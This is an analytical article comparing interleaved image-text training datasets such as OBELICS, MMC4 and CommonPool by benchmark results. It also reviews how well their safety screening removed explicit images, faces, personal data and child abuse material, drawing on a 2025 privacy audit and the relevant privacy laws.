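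The OBELICS team compared interleaved documents with image-text pairs more directly by training three 9-billion-parameter models: one on OBELICS, one on LAION's pairs and one on an equal mix. With four examples in the prompt, the OBELICS model matched the LAION model's performance after training on about a tenth as many images. It read much more text per image, though, so it didn't necessarily need only a tenth of the computing.

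The OBELICS model also had the higher average score, mainly because it was better at answering questions about pictures. The LAION model's scores on those questions rose at first and then slowly declined during training. The LAION model, which was trained on image-text pairs, was slightly better at captioning, classification and reading text in images. A model trained on both kinds of data did better than either model alone for the same number of images or amount of computing, so the two kinds complement each other.

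### IDEFICS against Flamingo and OpenFlamingo

Hugging Face then built IDEFICS, an open model in the style of Flamingo, with 80 billion parameters. OBELICS supplied 74% of the training tokens, and the rest came from LAION, Wikipedia pages and smaller caption datasets. Training took about two weeks on 512 A100 processors. With 32 examples in the prompt, IDEFICS was about level with the original Flamingo:

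| Test | Flamingo-80B | IDEFICS-80B |
|---|---|---|
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 113.8 | 116.6 |
| Flickr30k captions (CIDEr) | 75.4 | 81.1 |
| General questions (VQAv2) | 67.6 | 65.9 |
| Questions needing outside knowledge (OKVQA) | 57.8 | 57.8 |
| Questions about text in images (TextVQA) | 37.9 | 36.7 |
| Questions from blind users (VizWiz) | 49.8 | 50.0 |
| Detecting hateful memes (50 is chance) | 70.0 | 52.5 |

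The exception is hateful memes, on which IDEFICS was barely better than chance. On an eighth test, dialogue about pictures, the team reported results only for up to eight examples, and IDEFICS was behind in all of them. Still, IDEFICS was trained on open data and came close to a model that depended on DeepMind's private web pages.

The smaller IDEFICS-9B beat OpenFlamingo-9B by 56.5 to 55.8, averaging each model's best result on every test. *OBELICS* presents this as evidence that its data is better than MMC4. But the two models differ in much more than their interleaved data:

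| | OpenFlamingo-9B | IDEFICS-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | MPT-7B | LLaMA-7B |
| Image encoder | OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 | the larger OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 |
| Other training data | LAION-2B | LAION, Wikipedia, smaller caption datasets |
| Method of choosing words | compares several possible answers | takes the likeliest word each time |

The two models were also trained on different amounts of data. OpenFlamingo-9B was trained on 60 million MMC4 sequences with a median of 256 tokens, or roughly 15 billion tokens, while IDEFICS-9B's settings allowed for up to about 260 billion. The language model alone can also have a large effect. When Gao and colleagues replaced one small language model with another of similar size, accuracy on VQAv2 rose by 9 percentage points. A lead of 0.7 points is therefore almost no evidence that one dataset is better than the other.

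Li and colleagues made a fairer comparison for *OmniCorpus*. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on a million documents from each dataset and averaged its scores on two captioning and two question-answering tests:

| Training documents | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| MMC4 | 29.6 | 47.3 |
| OBELICS | 31.3 | 58.2 |
| OmniCorpus, filtered Common Crawl part | 28.3 | 58.7 |

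Models trained on OBELICS did far better than those trained on MMC4 when the prompt included examples. This is the best evidence that OBELICS is the better dataset, though some of the lead may have other causes. OBELICS documents have about twice as much text on average, so a million of them contain more training data. The type of model used also works better when images stay in their original positions, as OBELICS keeps them.

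### How much did interleaving matter?

At Apple, McKinzie, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *MM1*, trained small models on five mixes of captioned images and interleaved documents. As the share of captioned images grew, the average score with no examples in the prompt rose from 25.8% to 39.3%. With eight examples, the score stayed above 61% when at least half the data was interleaved, but fell to 45% with no interleaved data.

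These results support interleaving in general rather than OBELICS in particular. Apple's 600 million interleaved documents came from OBELICS and an internal collection, and OBELICS could have supplied at most a quarter of them. Long text may explain part of the benefit, because adding plain text to the captions also improved few-shot scores.

Apple's final MM1 recipe used 45% captions, 45% interleaved documents and 10% plain text. For the next version, *MM1.5* (2024), Apple changed the mix to 50% captions, 10% interleaved documents and 40% plain text. It chose the new mix by testing models after fine-tuning, instead of by their few-shot scores before fine-tuning. The new mix raised scores by 0.85 points on images containing text and by 0.99 on questions that require knowledge. Scores on tasks with several images, for which interleaved documents seem most suitable, fell by only 0.05. Apple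 reduced the interleaved data and increased the plain text at the same time, so the gain may come from the extra text.

This conflicts with *MM1*, which reports that the benefits of interleaved data persisted after fine-tuning. The OmniCorpus results are closer to those of *MM1.5*. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two models, only one of which had been through interleaved pre-training. With four examples in the prompt, that model scored 73.9 and the other scored 73.1. Without examples, they scored 76.5 and 76.3. When the team added few-shot examples to the fine-tuning data, the four-example score rose to 77.9. Fine-tuning can therefore teach much of the few-shot skill that made interleaved web pages attractive.

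### Later models and datasets

Teams other than the ones that made them have trained models on both datasets. *MM-Interleaved* (2024) describes a model trained on MMC4 and several sets of image-text pairs, with MMC4 sampled twice as often as any other set. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024), the paper on Hugging Face's Idefics3, lists MM1, Idefics2 and BLIP-3 among the models trained on OBELICS.

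Developers began to supplement web pages with other data, as Hugging Face did for Idefics2. According to *What matters when building vision-language models?* (2024), OBELICS provided 70% of the examples in the first stage of pre-training and 45% in the second, when Hugging Face added scanned documents and PDFs. The team also replaced alt text with machine-written captions, which raised the average score in a test from 49.8 to 52.9. With eight examples in the prompt, Idefics2 scored 57.9% on TextVQA, compared with 27.5% for IDEFICS-9B. Idefics2 also had a different language model, image encoder and design, so the improvement can't be credited to the data alone.

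The Idefics3 paper argues that web data teaches basic skills but leaves models weak at tasks such as understanding documents and solving visual mathematics problems. It proposes synthetic data made for those tasks, such as Docmatix, a set of 9.5 million questions and answers that a language model generated from the text of 1.3 million documents.

Other groups built much larger interleaved datasets. MINT-1T has 3.4 billion images, almost ten times as many as OBELICS. OmniCorpus has 8.6 billion images in 2.2 billion documents, taken from Common Crawl, Chinese websites and online videos. The video documents consist of still frames placed among the transcribed speech. Of the models compared, the one trained only on these video documents was the best at answering questions about pictures but the worst at writing captions.

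OmniCorpus's larger size did not by itself make its data better. Its score of 58.7 in the comparison with OBELICS comes from a filtered set of 200 million Common Crawl documents. A million documents drawn from the full set of 988 million gave only 54.5, below OBELICS. Filtering further, to 40 million or fewer, did not improve on 58.7. The Idefics3 paper suggests selecting pages for their educational content, which had already worked for text datasets but which nobody had yet tried on interleaved ones.

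## What did the safety screening remove, and what did it miss?

DataComp, Multimodal C4 and OBELICS all filter for pornography, and two of them also screen for faces. CommonPool's filters alone removed 3.2 billion image-text pairs. But they didn't cover identity documents or contact details, and a 2025 audit found passports, credit cards and résumés in the pool, along with faces that the blurring tool had missed.

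### Explicit content

Gadre and colleagues ran CommonPool's captions through Detoxify, a model that detects obscene, sexually explicit or threatening language. For the images, they trained a classifier on CLIP vectors of the same labelled pictures that LAION had used for LAION-5B, and checked it against Google's commercial image-safety service. They dropped every pair whose caption or image failed, about 19% of the total.

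MMC4's text needed less screening because C4 already excluded any page with a word from a list of obscenities. For the images, Zhu and colleagues reused CommonPool's classifier and discarded every image it rated at least 10% likely to be unsafe. This removed about a tenth of the remaining images. Many of the removed images were probably harmless, since pages with obscene words were already gone, but the team describes a hand check only of images that passed. Because CommonPool and MMC4 share a classifier, a type of unsafe image it fails to recognise can end up in both.

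In that hand check, Zhu and colleagues looked at about 3,700 images and found none that were unsafe, but a sample that small can't rule out hundreds of thousands of unsafe images in the full dataset. If a share $p$ of the images is unsafe, the chance of seeing none in a random sample of 3,700 is $(1-p)^{3700}$. That chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.08%, so at 95% confidence the sample rules out only shares above that. In a dataset of 571 million images, 0.08% is about 460,000. The true number could be far lower, but bringing the upper limit down to 1,000 would require checking about 1.7 million images and finding none unsafe.

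For OBELICS, Hugging Face used a different open-source classifier with a looser cut-off. The team found that the classifier wrongly flagged many ordinary portraits of women while passing similar portraits of men. It also misjudged pictures of people of colour more often. A strict cut-off would have removed a disproportionate share of pictures of these groups, so the team chose one that kept false alarms as rare as possible, which lets more pornography through. CommonPool's classifier has a different design, so it may not make the same mistakes.

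The team deleted any document in which the classifier flagged an image. It also removed images whose links contained "porn", "sex" or "xxx", a crude rule that also catches any link containing "Essex" or "Sussex". *OBELICS* reports that this step removed about 1% of documents, but an earlier text filter had already removed many pornographic pages. The team found no unsafe images in a sample of 250 documents. By the same calculation as for MMC4, up to 1.2% of documents, or 1.7 million, could still contain some.

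| | CommonPool | MMC4 | OBELICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter | toxicity model | list of obscene words (from C4) | limit on the share of flagged words |
| Image filter | classifier trained on LAION's labelled pictures | same classifier | different classifier, looser cut-off |
| Reported loss | 19% of pairs, text and images combined | 10% of images | 1% of documents, after the text filter |
| Faces | blurred during download | removed in a separate version | no measure described |

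### Faces

CommonPool keeps pictures of people but hides their faces. Gadre and colleagues ran the SCRFD face detector over the pool and recorded the position of every face it found. The download program then blurs those areas. In the team's tests, blurring made little difference to how well models performed.

The images on the original websites are unblurred, so users can switch the blurring off with a setting in the download program. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, the 2025 audit, points out that the recorded face positions make it easier to cut out and collect people's faces. Models trained on the blurred images could still predict race and gender much better than chance, either from the rest of the picture or from faces the detector had missed.

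In the CommonPool team's own evaluation, SCRFD found 90.5% of faces, compared with 93.8% for Amazon's commercial Rekognition service. About a quarter of SCRFD's detections were not faces.

Zhu and colleagues instead made a separate version of MMC4, called "fewer faces", from which they tried to remove every image showing a face. An accurate face detector would have been too slow to run on the whole dataset, so they ran one on 60,000 images and trained a much faster classifier to predict, from an image's CLIP vector, whether the detector would find a face. They set the classifier to catch 95% of the images in which the detector had found one. The filtering reduced the dataset from 571 million images to 375 million.

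The team then checked 912 of the remaining images by hand and found faces in 23. About half of the faces were tiny or blurred. Six images showed someone who could plausibly be identified, including two models in advertisements and a passer-by in a city photograph. If the sample is typical, about 9.5 million images in the fewer-faces version still show a face, and perhaps 2.5 million show an identifiable one, though six cases are too few for a reliable estimate.

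Removing an image protects people better than blurring it, because users can't restore it by changing a setting. But the full version of MMC4, which includes the removed images, is also public. In a sample of 836 images from that version, 28% had recognisable faces.

The OBELICS team filtered for pornography and opt-outs, but not faces. In the team's sample of 250 documents, 46% had pictures with faces. The team saw no obvious personal information in the text, except about public figures and people in the news. A sample of that size can't rule out rarer cases, such as a page with someone's passport number.

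### The 2025 audit of CommonPool

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, a team led by Rachel Hong of the University of Washington searched for personal information the screening had missed. In April 2025 the team downloaded CommonPool's small version, a random 0.1% of the whole, using the default settings. It extracted the text visible in the images and ran that text and the captions through Presidio, a Microsoft tool for finding names, addresses and identity numbers. Presidio often mistook random digits for account numbers, so the team checked matches by hand and counted only those it could confirm.

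They found credit cards with the holder's name and security code, driver's licences, US social security numbers, passports and birth certificates. One picture showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and medical condition in the caption. Another 142 captions or images linked a person's full name to their religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Of these, 139 showed faces, and the blurring tool would have missed 20 of them.

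The auditors counted résumés more systematically, in a category that included cover letters:

1. They searched the text in the images for words such as "resume" and "cover letter", which gave 3,634 images that still downloaded.
2. They discarded images that were illegible, obviously fake or not résumés at all, which left 805.
3. They looked for each person online and kept only those whose LinkedIn profile or other public page matched at least three details, such as a job title or graduation year. This left 168.

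The sample was a thousandth of the pool, so 168 résumés correspond to about 168,000 in the whole pool (95% confidence interval: 136,000 to 200,000). The true figure is probably higher, because the search focused on English and many people have no public profile to match. Most of the 168 gave contact details. Some also listed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the person's children. Many came from image-hosting sites such as Pinterest, where copies can remain after someone deletes the original.

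To measure how many faces the blurring tool misses, the auditors ran Rekognition on 100,000 random images. Rekognition found a face in 1,445 images where SCRFD had found none. The auditors checked these by hand: 854 showed real people, and the rest were drawings or false alarms. At that rate, the tool would leave people's faces unblurred in between 100 and 119 million of 12.8 billion images.

Most of these faces cover less than 400 square pixels, or about 20 by 20, so the people would be hard to recognise from their faces alone. But 52 of the 854 images came with a name, and 48 showed children under 13. The missed faces were also darker on average than the ones SCRFD found. The auditors suggest this may be because face detectors are known to work less well on dark skin, but dim lighting could have the same effect.

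The first version of *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, from June 2025, gave slightly higher minimums of 142,000 résumés and 102 million unblurred images. In the revised version, the auditors used the same counts but widened the margins of error to account for making several estimates at once, which lowered the minimums.

The face estimate shouldn't have surprised CommonPool's builders, because a detector that finds 90.5% of faces misses 95 million in every billion. SCRFD marked a face in about a quarter of the auditors' images, which would be 3.2 billion images in the whole pool. If three quarters of those really contain faces, as the builders' evaluation suggests, the detector would have missed about 250 million more. This calculation is rough because it applies error rates for faces to whole images, but it suggests that 100 million is a cautious minimum. The auditors counted only images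 in which SCRFD found no face and Rekognition found one, so they left out crowd scenes in which SCRFD blurred some faces and missed others.

Blurring also doesn't remove the data stored inside an image file. Cameras often record where and when a picture was taken, and CommonPool's download program saves this information. About 102,000 images in the sample had a location field. The auditors examined 5,000 of these and found exact coordinates in 28.6%, which suggests about 29,000 such images in the sample, itself a thousandth of the pool. About 6% of the images with coordinates also contained a full name.

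CommonPool's builders had warned users about some of this. They wrote in the documentation that it is "highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset" and recommended the data for academic research only. But they chose a licence that permits commercial use, and users have downloaded DataComp's datasets more than 2.2 million times.

### Does privacy law apply?

The auditors argue that companies that train models on CommonPool have duties under privacy law, even though the images came from websites anyone could visit. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* compares three laws:

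| Law | Whom it binds | Information already public |
|---|---|---|
| EU's GDPR | organisations of any size that operate in the EU, or that serve or monitor people there | covered |
| California's CCPA | for-profit businesses above certain limits, such as $25 million in yearly revenue | exempt under conditions |
| Oregon's OCPA | organisations that handle data on at least 100,000 residents, including many non-profits | exempt under conditions |

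The European law poses the clearest problem, since it protects personal data wherever it comes from. A company needs a legal basis to use such data. It can get consent, which is impossible with millions of strangers, or show that its legitimate interest outweighs theirs. Health information and some other sensitive data need a stronger justification. People can also ask to see or delete their data, but a company would struggle to find one person's data among 12.8 billion pairs. The law makes some allowances for scientific research, which may help academics more than companies.

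The two American states exempt "publicly available" information, which covers government records, widely distributed media and information that a company reasonably believes the person made public. The auditors contend that a crawler can't form such a belief, because it has no information about who uploaded a picture or for what audience. They traced one social security number to a social media account in the holder's name, but CommonPool's link led to a copy on a different site. Even if the holder had deleted the original, the copy would have stayed in the dataset.

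They conclude from this that CommonPool as a whole doesn't qualify for the exemption. That goes further than their evidence, because they also accept that parts of it, such as pictures from news sites, probably qualify. A court could exempt those parts and protect the rest. That wouldn't help a company much, because it would have to sort billions of images by who published them and why.

The laws probably affect companies that use CommonPool more than the people who built it. California's law applies only to businesses, and the auditors think it likely didn't cover the academic team. They cite Clearview AI, which scraped photos from social media and had to pay large fines, as a precedent in Europe. But Clearview built a search engine for faces, while DataComp's models learn to match pictures with captions, so regulators might treat the two differently.

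### Opting out

Hugging Face checked the images in OBELICS against a database run by Spawning, a company that lets creators refuse the use of their work in AI training. According to *OBELICS*, this removed 0.047% of the images. The figure is a poor measure of how many creators would object, because they have to know the database exists before they can use it.

The team had also meant to remove whole web pages whose owners had opted out, but left them in by mistake. According to the dataset's page on Hugging Face, these made up 4.25% of OBELICS as of July 2023, or about 6 million documents. Hugging Face then added a corrected version without them.

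The correction helps only if people download the new version. Hugging Face can't delete old copies from other people's computers, and those copies still contain the text of the removed pages and the links to their images. Models trained on the old version don't change either. The corrected version also reflects opt-outs as of a single date, so it still includes pages whose owners objected a month later.

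Hugging Face offers Spawning's opt-out tool for CommonPool as well. Website owners can also refuse by using a robots.txt file, which tells crawlers which parts of a site to avoid. Common Crawl obeys these files, but CommonPool uses crawls from 2014 to 2022, before many sites began to bar AI companies. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* reports that CommonPool's download program ignores the current robots.txt files. By default, the program follows a separate tag that owners can attach to individual images, which blocked about 51,000 downloads in the auditors' sample.

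Some websites now refuse such downloads. Of the 2.7 million links that failed in the audit, about 19% failed because the server denied access. One site that now requires a login accounts for 0.4% of CommonPool, or roughly 50 million images. The auditors couldn't tell whether the site already required a login when CommonPool's builders downloaded the images. People who downloaded the images earlier still have them.

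### Child abuse images

In December 2023 David Thiel of Stanford University reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material. LAION withdrew the dataset. It removed 2,236 links after comparing the data with lists of known abuse material, and released the result as Re-LAION-5B in August 2024. Child-protection organisations keep these lists of web addresses and digital fingerprints of images so that others can find copies without looking at them.

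The removed links make up about 1 in 2.6 million of LAION-5B's pairs. At that rate, a hand check of 3,700 random images has about a 1 in 700 chance of including any. Pornography filters probably remove some of these images, but filtering doesn't prove that none are left.

CommonPool is an obvious candidate for the same check, because it and LAION-5B both draw on Common Crawl and its builders acknowledge that the two overlap substantially. The original papers on CommonPool, MMC4 and OBELICS describe no comparison with lists of known abuse images. All three datasets came out before Thiel's report, and there seems to be no public record of a later check on any of them or of a cleaned reissue like LAION's.

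An organisation with its own list of SHA-256 hashes could fairly easily run a first check of CommonPool by comparing its list with the hashes in the dataset's metadata. This would find exact copies without downloading any pictures, but it would miss resized or re-saved copies. Finding those would require the images themselves and a perceptual hash, a fingerprint that stays nearly the same when a picture is resized.
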